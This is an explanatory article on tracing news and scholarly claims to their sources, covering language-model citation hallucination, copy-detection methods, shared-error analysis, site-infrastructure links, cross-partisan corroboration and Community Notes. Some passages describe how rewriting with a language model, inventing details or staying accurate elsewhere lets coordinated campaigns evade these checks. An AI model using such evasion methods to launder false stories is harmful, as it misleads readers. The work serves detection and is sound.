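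Scholarly references are an imperfect record of where authors got their information. Simkin and Roychowdhury studied how misprints spread between reference lists and estimated that authors copy 70–90% of citations without reading the original, according to *sciwrite-lint* (2026). A shared misprint is good evidence that an author copied a citation but weaker evidence that they didn't read the paper, since someone can read a paper and still copy its details from another list.

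Citing the original doesn't fully protect against distortion either. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) compared original findings with later papers' accounts of them, using 13 million pairs of sentences. If an intermediate paper described a finding inaccurately, later papers that cited both that paper and the original strayed even further from the original. Likewise, a writer who cited the property register might still have relied on the blogger's account of it.

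### References that lead nowhere

Language models have added a new kind of false citation by inventing references. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of the references they supplied. *sciwrite-lint* reports that the same project found the same invented reference in 16 papers. A program that only counted shared references would treat this nonexistent work as an established source.

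Estimates of how many invented references reach the literature vary widely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. Some real references always fail to match, so the team counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. They put the rate in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, at 0.27% for August 2025, or about one reference in 370. They projected 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections studied.

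A *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports the study's total as 4,046 among 125.6 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, or about one in 31,000. The earlier starting date explains part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the difference in method, since identifying individual fabrications misses many that a statistical estimate includes. Both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

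Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before review) to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

AI answers have the same problem with web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 addresses cited by ten models, most of them now several generations old. They classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By this test, 3–13% of the addresses had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, did worse on average than models that search once, mostly because of Google's agent. It invented 13.3% of its addresses, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

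Dead links are easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking addresses, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors.

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that when research agents searched more deeply, their links still worked and stayed on topic, but their factual accuracy declined. Someone tracing a claim therefore has to read the page after checking that the link works.

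### Reading each step with a language model

Greenberg's method took a lot of reading, which a language model could do faster. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes a system that extracts a path of citations beneath a claim and has a model compare the documents at each step with those at the next. Checking each step can reveal where a hypothesis was restated as fact or where "hospital patients" became "patients." *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes searching citation graphs for the earliest relevant source to establish how old the evidence is. That source may not contain data, so tracing a claim would still require checking what kind of source it is.

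To test such systems, researchers need citations they know are wrong. For part of the dataset in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), annotators started with answers to questions about research papers and the passages that justified them. They turned each answer into a correct citation, then distorted it in a specified way and recorded the reason, so every error has a known cause. But deliberate distortions may be easier to spot than the gradual changes that real claims undergo over several papers. The test also supplies the references, whereas a system checking a news story that credits "local media" would first have to work out which page to open.

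## Detecting copied and rewritten reports by computer

When a story credits only "local media," a program can look for its source by comparing its wording with that of other stories. The usual method divides each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct shingles that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. It is 0 if the texts share no shingles and 1 if they have exactly the same ones.

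Suppose the blog post begins, "The minister's family secretly bought the Grand Hotel last spring." These ten words contain eight three-word shingles, from "the minister's family" to "hotel last spring."

| Version | Text | Shingles | Shared with the post | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprint | The minister's family secretly bought the Grand Hotel | 6 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Rewrite | Last spring, relatives of the minister quietly acquired the Grand Hotel | 9 | 1 | 1/16 = 0.06 |

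The rewrite makes the same claim as the post, but the only shingle they share is "the Grand Hotel."

### Finding near-copies among many articles

Checking every pair in a collection of 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons. MinHash makes this manageable by reducing each article to a short list of numbers. A formula assigns every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each article. The chance that two articles have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. For the post and its reprint, any of the eight shingles is equally likely to get the lowest number, and six of the eight appear in both texts, so the chance is 6/8.

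Repeating this with 64 formulas and counting the matches gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.06. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups articles that share some of these numbers, so the program compares only likely copies.

Metales and colleagues used this method to find that 18.9% of their 200,000 articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They took five-word shingles from the first 2,000 characters of each article and looked for pairs of articles with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6. They then joined the pairs into 12,243 chains, so that if article A matched B and B matched C, all three belonged to one chain. Most chains (7,550) involved only two outlets, but 165 involved 11 to 50.

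Joining pairs this way could link unrelated articles through a series of partial matches, but it rarely did. In chains of three or more, 98% of the articles were near-copies of the earliest one. The earliest article may not be the original, because every article in the chain could derive from a press release outside the collection.

Deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles removed most false matches, such as the two login pages. In a sample of 150 pairs, this raised the share of matches that reflected real dependence from 82% to 97%, but it also removed seven real matches.

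The program was tested on 200 articles edited as a client newspaper might edit them, with the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text removed. It linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. Three language models then rewrote the same articles, keeping every fact, name and number, and the program linked none of the 600 rewrites. An operator with a language model can therefore get past text matching at almost no cost.

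### How much of the news is copied

Estimates of copying are much higher when researchers look for copied passages instead of near-identical articles. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) examined 2.5 million documents that French newspapers, broadcasters, websites and news agencies put online in 2013. It found that 32.6% of the content was original, and that more than 73% of the documents about news events contained some text from another outlet.

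Much of this text came from agencies the outlets subscribed to. Without agency text, the average share copied from others was 16%. When an outlet copied from an article, it took only 9.4% of the text on average, which is usually too little for a program that looks for near-identical articles to detect. The French figures therefore don't contradict the 18.9%. Excluding agency material, outlets named the competitor they had copied in only 3.4% of documents.

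*Infini-News* (2026) describes a tool that researchers can use to check whether a sentence has been copied. It searches 1.3 billion news articles for exact wording and deliberately keeps the duplicates.

### Comparing names, numbers and quotations

A reporter who investigates separately usually finds something the earlier report lacks, such as another witness or a different figure. A rewrite usually adds little. Metales and colleagues turned this difference into an "entity-novelty" test, which calculates:

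novelty = names, numbers, dates and quotations found only in the later report / all those in the later report

The program treats the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. Suppose the blog post gives the minister's name, the hotel, the city, the price and the month of the sale. A rewrite that repeats these five details and adds the mayor's name has a novelty of 1/6, or 0.17. The register report repeats the minister, the hotel and the city but adds the company's name, its registration number, the date of the entry and two directors. Its novelty is 5/8, or 0.63.

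The researchers tested pairs of real articles about the same event and rewrites by phi4, a small language model. Two of the researchers labeled the real pairs without seeing the scores and agreed that 100 pairs were independent and 63 had the same source.

| Later report | Median novelty | Share treated as copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
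| Journalist's story from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The test caught 81% of rewrites by a second model and 90% of those by a third. It did worse when the researchers told phi4 to add three or four plausible names, numbers, places or quotes, because the program counts invented details as new information.

A more serious weakness is that the test catches only 17% of rewritten stories in ordinary journalism. Journalists who rewrite an agency story or press release tend to add names and figures, so the result resembles separate reporting. Raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5 would catch 30% of these stories, but it would also misclassify 5% of independent reports as copies. The test also ignores what a report says about the people it names, so it would count "the minister confirmed the sale" and "the minister denied the sale" as copies.

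One missed copy can do a lot of damage, because it looks like a second source and some language models treat extra copies as confirmation. The researchers therefore had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times. The test missed 6% of the rewrites. These misses were concentrated in a few articles, so only 15% of the sets of ten contained at least one, compared with about 46% if the misses had been scattered at random. When the rewrites included invented details, the test missed 20% of the rewrites, and half of the sets contained at least one miss.

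### Other ways to recognize a rewrite

TF-IDF, an older measure from search engines, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so "hotel" would count for more than "said." Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model produces for each text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Metales and colleagues compared these measures in two ways. They set each measure to wrongly flag 5% of a comparison set and counted the rewrites it caught. They also calculated the AUC, the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen copy as more copy-like than a randomly chosen independent report. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1.

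| Method | Rewrites caught at 5% false alarms | AUC for journalists' same-source stories |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word shingles | 6% | 0.90 |
| TF-IDF | 64% | 0.80 |
| Embeddings | 46–75% | At most 0.76 |
| Entity novelty | 91% | 0.61–0.63 |

The novelty test's lead on rewrites may be smaller than it looks. A program had selected the comparison set, and 21 of the 40 pairs the researchers checked were about different events. Against the 100 pairs the researchers had labeled as independent, TF-IDF and the novelty test both had an AUC of 0.98 on rewrites, and the best embedding model had 0.97. Leaving out quotations made no difference or helped slightly, so nearly all the useful information was in the names and numbers.

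It is hard to tell copied reports from independent ones with embeddings because two independent reports of the same event mean almost the same thing. Shingles work best on journalists' stories because some of them keep long passages from the source. The two tests therefore complement each other, and a system can run both.

Embeddings are more useful for translated copies, which share almost no wording with the original. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 articles that 15 foreign agencies had sent it in seven languages. The opening of an article was usually original, and reused material tended to come later. Only 4.4% of the matches paired one sentence with one other sentence. In the rest, sentences matched several others, as they would if editors had combined or split sentences.

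The paper reports reuse in 52% of the Slovenian agency's articles, but only 387 of the 1,037 articles (37%) still had a match after the researchers removed matches in which the Slovenian article came first. Some of the remaining matches may also be separate accounts of the same facts, because in testing the method gave high scores to paraphrases and to similar sentences with different meanings. The busiest periods reflected standard phrasing for closely related events.

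### Shared mistakes

Some sources, such as online bookstores that list a book's authors, publish bare facts with little wording to compare. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, look for shared mistakes instead. Two careful sources often agree because both are right, but they rarely make the same mistake independently. Shared misprints in scholars' reference lists are evidence of copying for the same reason.

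Suppose each source gets 20% of its facts wrong, and each fact has ten equally likely wrong values. Two independent sources are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. They are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and they give the same wrong value in a tenth of those cases, so the probability that they share an error is 0.004.

Now suppose one source copies 80% of its entries from the other and finds the rest itself. The copied entries are right 80% of the time, and the others behave as if the sources were independent. The probabilities become:

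- same correct value: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768
- same wrong value: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.1608
- different values: 0.2 × 0.356 = 0.0712

The probability that independent sources give different values is 1 − 0.64 − 0.004 = 0.356. For each outcome, the likelihood ratio for copying is the probability under copying divided by the probability under independence.

| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
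|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | 0.004 | 0.1608 | 40.2 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.0712 | 0.2 |

Bayes' rule combines these ratios. Suppose two websites list the owners of the same ten hotels, and there is a 20% chance beforehand that one copies the other. If they share eight correct answers and differ on two, the probability of copying falls to about 4%. If one of the eight shared answers is wrong instead, the probability rises to 59%.

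To use these ratios, a program has to know which answers are wrong, and finding that out is usually the purpose of comparing sources. Dong and colleagues deal with this by estimating copying and truth in turn:

1. Estimate how likely each pair of sources is to be dependent, allowing for the possibility that any value they share is right or wrong.
2. Let the sources vote on each fact, but reduce a source's vote if it probably copied. With a 59% chance of copying, the second hotel website would get 1 − 0.8 × 0.59, or 0.53 of a vote.
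3. Treat the winning values as true and estimate the dependence again.
4. Repeat until the winning values stop changing.

Their example has five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Only one source gets all five right, and two others copy from a third, with some errors. A simple majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. The program initially puts the probability of copying between two of the sources at 87%, because they agree on three employers. This falls to 18% after the first vote suggests that all three shared answers are correct. The program then gets four employers right, and it gets the fifth when it also gives more weight to sources that have been accurate on other facts.

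The researchers also tried the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting found the correct authors for 71% of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%. The figure reached 89% when the program also accounted for each store's accuracy and treated similar spellings as partial agreement.

A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when it is easy to make. If everyone who gets a fact wrong gives the same wrong answer, the ratio falls from 40.2 to 4.2. A yes-or-no claim such as "the family owns the hotel" has only one wrong answer, so the method is more useful for details such as names, dates and prices. Two writers may also repeat the same error because both consulted the same faulty register. The method can easily miss a copier whose source makes no mistakes.

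In simulations, the researchers tried to overturn a true value supported by honest sources. Even 1,000 falsifiers failed if they copied everything from one another. Six were enough if the followers copied only half of their values from a leader and chose the rest at random, because this made them look independent. Four succeeded when the leader was right about everything else and the followers copied 80% of the leader's values. Overturning five true values in this way took more than 700 falsifiers. A campaign to plant one important lie can therefore benefit from being accurate about everything else.

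*Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* later extended the method to sources that copy from several others, share a source, or copy from a copier. Checking for copying can make a search for the true values 10 to 100 times slower, according to Li, Dong and colleagues in *Scaling up Copy Detection*.

### Evidence outside the text

Two sites run by one operator can avoid all of these tests by publishing different stories with different details. Other records may still connect the sites, but each kind can also have an innocent explanation.

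| Signal | Innocent cause | When it misses dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Same agency credit | Both outlets subscribe to the agency | An editor removed the credit, or the source wasn't an agency |
| Same owner | A newspaper group has separate newsrooms | The owner hides behind several companies |
| Close publication times | An event happened in public, or an embargo ended | The operator spreads out the stories or changes their dates |
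| Links between the sites | A media group promotes its own titles | The operator avoids linking them |
| Same server address | Unrelated customers use the same cheap hosting service | The operator rents a server for each site |
| Same analytics account or usernames | One web designer built sites for several clients | The operator opens new accounts for each site |

**Agency credits** are easy to check but often missing. Metales and colleagues examined 167 pairs of articles that a program had matched as covering the same event, and found that only 9 pairs shared an agency or press-release credit. They read 40 of the pairs and found that seven shared a source. A credit can also make an article look more dependent on the agency or press release than it is, if the outlet did further reporting.

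Establishing who owns a site may take some work. CJR's *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center, found 450 American sites, operated by five companies, that presented themselves as local or business news. Many of the sites did not disclose the connection. In two weeks, 189 of them published about 15,000 different stories more than 50,000 times in total.

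*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) identified part of the same network by a different method, an algorithm that infers connections between sites from how stories spread among them. The algorithm grouped 338 sites with names such as northalaskanews.com, and further investigation found that they had a single owner, Metric Media, one of the five companies. But it also grouped 334 international sites whose top story was about company profits. The algorithm can group sites because they cover the same subject, so ownership records were essential for establishing a common owner.

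**Publication times** are less revealing than they seem. Cagé and colleagues found that other French outlets reproduced a quarter of news stories in under four minutes, though the average was 169 minutes. Telegram posts usually took five to ten minutes to reach Pravda sites, which is therefore not unusual for online news.

Times are more useful for ruling out a direction of copying, because an article can't have copied one that appeared later. This check removed more than half of the 8,432 sentence matches that Kuntur and colleagues found. Their data recorded when the Slovenian agency received each foreign article, but a system that reads the open web often lacks this information. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) studied the pages behind AI answers about one news episode and found an exact publication time for only 33.3% of pages from premium publishers and 58.4% of the others.

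**Links** can reveal groups of sites that promote one another. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) describes such groups in the Pravda network, and smaller sites that appeared to boost a few larger ones. Links from outside sites should be analyzed separately, because many people who linked to Pravda articles had no connection to the operation.

**Hosting records and shared accounts** have exposed some of the largest networks. *PAPERWALL* (2024), a report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, began with six Italian-language sites that a newspaper had linked to China. These sites had used three server addresses over two years. Citizen Lab looked up what else had used those addresses and arrived at a list of 74 domains, four of which it considered doubtful because they had used an address before or after the rest of the network did. It also applied this process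 to sites that a South Korean agency had exposed, which helped bring the total to 123.

The three addresses were good evidence of a single operator because each could have hosted thousands of domains, yet together they had fewer than 100 recorded uses. The active sites also all used Tencent's cloud service, but that alone would have been weak evidence, since anyone with a phone number and a payment card can rent space there. Report URI's *Threat Intelligence* gives the same warning about cheap shared hosting and delivery networks, which serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same addresses.

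The usernames on the articles supported the connection. "Tina" had posted on 44 of the sites, "Chunqt" on 28 and "Sophia" on 26. The sites mostly published ordinary news copied from local media, along with press releases. A method that scores sources by their accuracy on other subjects might therefore have rated them as reliable.

A shared Google Analytics ID can link networks of sites that have no server addresses in common. Google Analytics counts a site's visitors, and its ID appears in the code of each page, where anyone can read it. The sites in the Tow Center's investigation used about 25 server addresses, but the largest network, with nearly 130 sites, shared none of them with the other networks. However, its parent company's website had the same Google Analytics ID as sites belonging to a supposedly separate company.

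Finding propaganda sites among all the sites on the web is much harder using technical records alone. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained a program on 33 features of a site's domain name, security certificate and hosting. It performed well on a prepared collection with equal numbers of disinformation, news and other sites, with an AUC of 0.95 for disinformation. They then ran it for five days on more than 1.3 million sites and checked 100 that it had labeled as disinformation. Only about five were, because disinformation sites are so rare that even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

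Ordinary business arrangements can make certificates misleading evidence for such a program. A newspaper group may use one certificate for all its titles, and a cheap hosting company may put unrelated customers on the same one. Hounsel and colleagues also found that Google Analytics IDs didn't improve their results. This is consistent with the Tow Center's experience, because an ID can show that two sites have the same operator but not whether either is honest.

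Checking the twelve hotel reports is easier than searching the whole web, because the system only needs to find out which of those twelve sites are connected. A shared account would be strong evidence of a connection. But if two bloggers run their own sites and agree on a false story by phone, there may be no technical record for the system to find.

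## Requiring agreement across the political divide

Because bloggers who collude on a false story probably want the same thing, the cross-partisan rule requires reports from both political sides. A campaign then has to get its story past editors who would prefer it to be false.

A person or a program could apply the rule in six steps:

1. State the claim exactly and work out which side it would hurt.
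2. Set aside unreliable outlets and place the rest on a political scale.
3. Read each report to see whether the outlet itself stands behind the claim.
4. Merge reports that copy one another into a single chain. If a chain spans both sides, count it only for the side where it started.
5. Count the separate reports that remain on each side.
6. Record the claim as reported by both sides, reported by one side, or disputed.

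The first step determines whose report is worth looking for. The hotel story hurts the minister's party, so a report in a paper that supports the party would be the most informative. If the story were about an opposition leader, the same paper would be eager to print it, so its report would be less informative. When a claim hurts neither side, such as the date of a summit, agreement between left and right adds no more than agreement between any two separate outlets.

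### Choosing outlets and reading what they print

AllSides and Ad Fontes Media publish charts that place the major American outlets on a left-right scale, and Ad Fontes also rates their reliability. Community Notes, a system in which volunteers correct misleading posts on the social network X, provides some evidence that such ratings reflect real political divisions. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) estimated volunteers' political positions from how they rated one another's corrections. These positions correlated at 0.74 with the Ad Fontes bias ratings of the outlets the volunteers cited.

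PolymarketGuide's *Source Corroboration* recommends a version of the cross-partisan rule to people who bet on Polymarket, a site where users trade on the outcomes of events. Some of these bets depend on "a consensus of credible reporting." The guide suggests looking for "cross-spectrum corroboration," meaning that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources report the same facts. NPR, BBC News and Fox News would be enough together, but the New York Post, Fox News and The Daily Wire would not, because all three lean right.

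The guide is unofficial. PolymarketGuide's *Welcome* page calls it "an independent knowledge base," and Polymarket's own explanation of how bets are settled contains no such rule. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. If two proposals in a row are disputed, holders of a digital token vote on the outcome. Voters may find the guide persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

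A longer page, PolymarketGuide's *A Consensus of Credible Reporting*, addresses several of the other choices. It puts reliability before politics, so one credible report counts for more than any number of sensationalist outlets. Several articles that refer to the same CNN story do not corroborate it. The guide makes an exception for news agencies, sometimes accepting a single clear report from Reuters or the Associated Press. That may be sensible for settling a bet, but it relies on the agency's accuracy, not on agreement between political sides.

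Outlets often repeat a rival's story without endorsing it. A paper that supports the minister might run the headline "Opposition blog accuses minister over hotel." The headline would be accurate even if the minister had not bought a hotel, so it shouldn't count as corroboration. The paper's report should count if it states the purchase as a fact and explains how its reporter knows. It should also count if the paper prints the minister's admission, even alongside an editorial defending the purchase.

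Silence is harder to interpret. PolymarketGuide warns against reading a lack of denials from credible outlets as agreement. Silence doesn't mean the outlets disagree either, since they may not have heard the story, may still be checking it, or may hope it goes away.

### Why a reluctant confirmation counts for more

Suppose again that the hotel story has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reports it. An opposition paper would print it 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. A paper allied with the minister would print it 50% of the time if it were true but only 5% of the time if it were false, because its editors would demand proof before hurting their own side. Its ratio is 10. By Bayes' rule:

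| Reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One opposition paper | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Two opposition papers, working separately | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One opposition paper and one allied paper, working separately | 20 to 9 | 69% |

The allied paper's report is stronger evidence than reports from three more opposition papers would be. Its reluctance to print stories about the minister makes its report valuable only if the paper is more likely to print true ones than false ones.

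Most of the gain disappears if both papers ran the same agency story. If the allied paper's website publishes everything the agency sends, its copy has a ratio of 1. The two reports together then provide only as much evidence as the agency's story, and if that has a ratio of 2, the probability stays at 18%. An editor who reads the story first might catch an obvious error. If the allied paper would run the agency's story 50% of the time when it was true and 40% of the time when it was false, the probability would rise to 22%. A very reliable agency could justify much more confidence, but that would be due to its reporting and not to the politics of the papers that bought the story.

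The number of outlets required from each side also matters, as does the number that could qualify. Suppose ten allied papers each decide separately, with the same 50% and 5% chances.

| Requirement | True stories that pass | False stories that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular allied paper | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Any one of the ten | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Any two of the ten | 99% | 9% | 11.5 |

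Among ten papers, there is a good chance that at least one will make a mistake. A single confirming report is therefore very weak evidence when a program accepts any of several hundred outlets as "the other side". Requiring two separate reports solves most of this problem with little downside, but only where many outlets cover the subject.

With the same numbers, silence from the only allied paper has a likelihood ratio of 50% divided by 95%, or 0.53, which brings the probability back down from 18% to about 10%. If the paper were more partisan, it might print the story only 10% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Its confirmation would still have a ratio of 10, but its silence would lower the probability only from 18% to 17%. Requiring this paper's confirmation would mean rejecting 90% of true stories that embarrassed the minister.

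### How Community Notes finds agreement

No published experiment appears to have tested the cross-partisan rule against coordinated flooding. The nearest large body of evidence comes from Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes correcting posts on X, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a simple majority decided which notes the public saw. In March 2022, X replaced this rule with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Meta later adopted the same approach.

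The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then tries to reproduce all the ratings with this equation:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The positions are points on a line, which in the United States closely follows the division between left and right. The algorithm infers which side raters are on from which of them tend to like the same notes, without being given their politics.

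Suppose the baseline and a rater's leniency add up to 0.2, and a partisan note has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a position of 0.8. For a rater on the same side, at 0.7, the predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.96. For a rater at −0.7, it is −0.16, which in practice means "not helpful." A second note has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a position of 0, so both raters should give it about 0.8. The algorithm gives the second note a higher helpfulness score because it attributes the partisan note's popularity to politics.

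To appear in public, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass some further checks. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the helpfulness requirement is also a requirement for volume. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, approximately according to this formula:

helpfulness = average rating left after removing the other terms × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

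A note needs about nine ratings to reach 0.40 if its average is 0.8, and about 18 if its average is 0.6. Laprevotte looked at undecided notes that met every other main condition and found that a third had high enough ratings but not enough of them. Many would never get more ratings because raters had moved on to other posts.

### What the bridging rule lets through and what it holds back

The notes that X publishes about COVID-19 are mostly accurate. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 such notes to be accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a less favorable result for health notes, with an AI evaluator judging 14% of those that people had rated helpful to be incorrect. Some of those disagreements may be the evaluator's mistakes, but two human experts who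 reviewed 89 such notes found recurring problems, including claims that the cited source did not support.

*Fact-check?* (2026) can be used to estimate how much the raters' agreement adds. It covered 19,042 posts that users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Someone had written a critical note on 25.4% of the posts Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Among posts with such a note, X displayed one on 27.5% of the false posts and 15.5% of the true ones. Displayed notes were therefore about 4.5 times as common on false posts as on true ones. The decision to display a note contributed a factor of only 1.8, and note writers' choice of which posts to criticize contributed the other 2.5. Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard, and more than a third of the notes displayed on "true" posts raised matters such as missing context without disputing the main claim.

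About nine in ten notes never reach the public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12.0% of notes criticizing a post were displayed, up to March 2025. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found 9.4% for notes written between January 2024 and June 2026, and the share in Laprevotte's data for November 2025 to August 2026 is 10.7%. Meta has published about 6% of its notes. Notes that do appear are often late, and Laprevotte puts the average delay at 26 hours. In early 2025, half of them appeared within about 15 hours of the original post, so some very slow notes raise the average. Most misleading posts get the bulk of their attention before a note appears.

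Political notes do worse than others, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in four elections.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, which few people defend for political reasons. A cross-partisan rule for news would probably have the same weakness and work best on claims that neither side has a reason to protect.

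Much of what the algorithm holds back seems to be useful. Laprevotte designed a less demanding rule that publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those behind several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, it added 35,945 notes. When raters whom X had chosen at random judged these notes helpful or unhelpful, 85.8% of their verdicts were favorable, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's algorithm published and 90.8% for all the notes X published. The looser rule would make notes harder to block, but it would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published.

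A group can also block good notes, which requires no fake agreement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that a hostile minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress notes it targeted. Even with honest raters, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in every realistic setting tested. It withheld only 1.3% when every simulated rater rated every note, so the main difficulty is that most real notes get few ratings.

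Coordinated accounts can also fake agreement across sides. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), a team that includes X employees, found that such accounts could make some lower-quality notes appear to have support from both sides. X has since introduced countermeasures.

Raters don't always judge independently, either. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that contributors in the minority increasingly rated notes the way the majority did, perhaps because they anticipated the outcome. Newspapers' coverage can converge in the same way if their editors watch each other's front pages. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a disproportionate share of ratings comes from a small group of very active users, who are more politically polarized than the rest.

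### Approval by raters and corroboration by outlets

Community Notes raters read the same note and usually the same links. A thousand of them can approve a note without anyone having interviewed a witness or checked a register. Their agreement can show that the note isn't merely partisan, but it can't correct an error in the note's source. Two newspapers that investigate separately may each find evidence the other lacks. The record of Community Notes therefore shows how well cross-party approval screens out partisan material, but not how much two politically opposed newsrooms add to each other's evidence.

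Requiring agreement across the political divide can keep accurate corrections from being displayed. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had loaded some candidates' totals a minute before the others, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt had received 21,870 votes in the two updates, more than either main rival. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, counted 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but X displayed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters were deadlocked.

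Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, had meanwhile checked the county's records and called the claim false. His political allies were spreading the rumor, so this was a reluctant confirmation of the correction. A rule based on sources would have given his statement a high likelihood ratio. The bridging algorithm could not, because it uses only people's ratings of a note.

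Politically balanced ratings can still help with the second step of the cross-partisan rule, choosing which outlets to trust. In 2019, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two surveys in which about 2,000 Americans rated their trust in 60 news sites. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than hyperpartisan sites or sites that published fabricated news. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. The ratings became much less useful when the researchers excluded ratings from people who didn't know the site. Unfamiliarity had evidently helped lower the scores of bad sites, and it could also lower the score of an honest new site.

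*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), which Pennycook and Rand later wrote with two colleagues, tested ratings of individual articles. Fact-checkers rated 207 articles, and each layperson rated 20 of them from the headline and opening sentence. Small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Facebook supplied the articles, many of them because its software predicted that they might be misleading, so the test resembled the work a platform has to do. But laypeople who read so little of an article are judging plausibility, and a campaign that invents a plausible story, such as the purchase of a hotel, could get past them.

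Fact-checkers agree more than their ratings suggest. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) reports a comparison of 749 matching claims checked by both Snopes and PolitiFact. The two gave different ratings to 228 of them, but only one real conflict remained after the researchers allowed for different scales, dates and wording. This suggests that the checkers are consistent, but it isn't cross-partisan agreement, because the two organizations don't represent opposing parties and may consult the same records.

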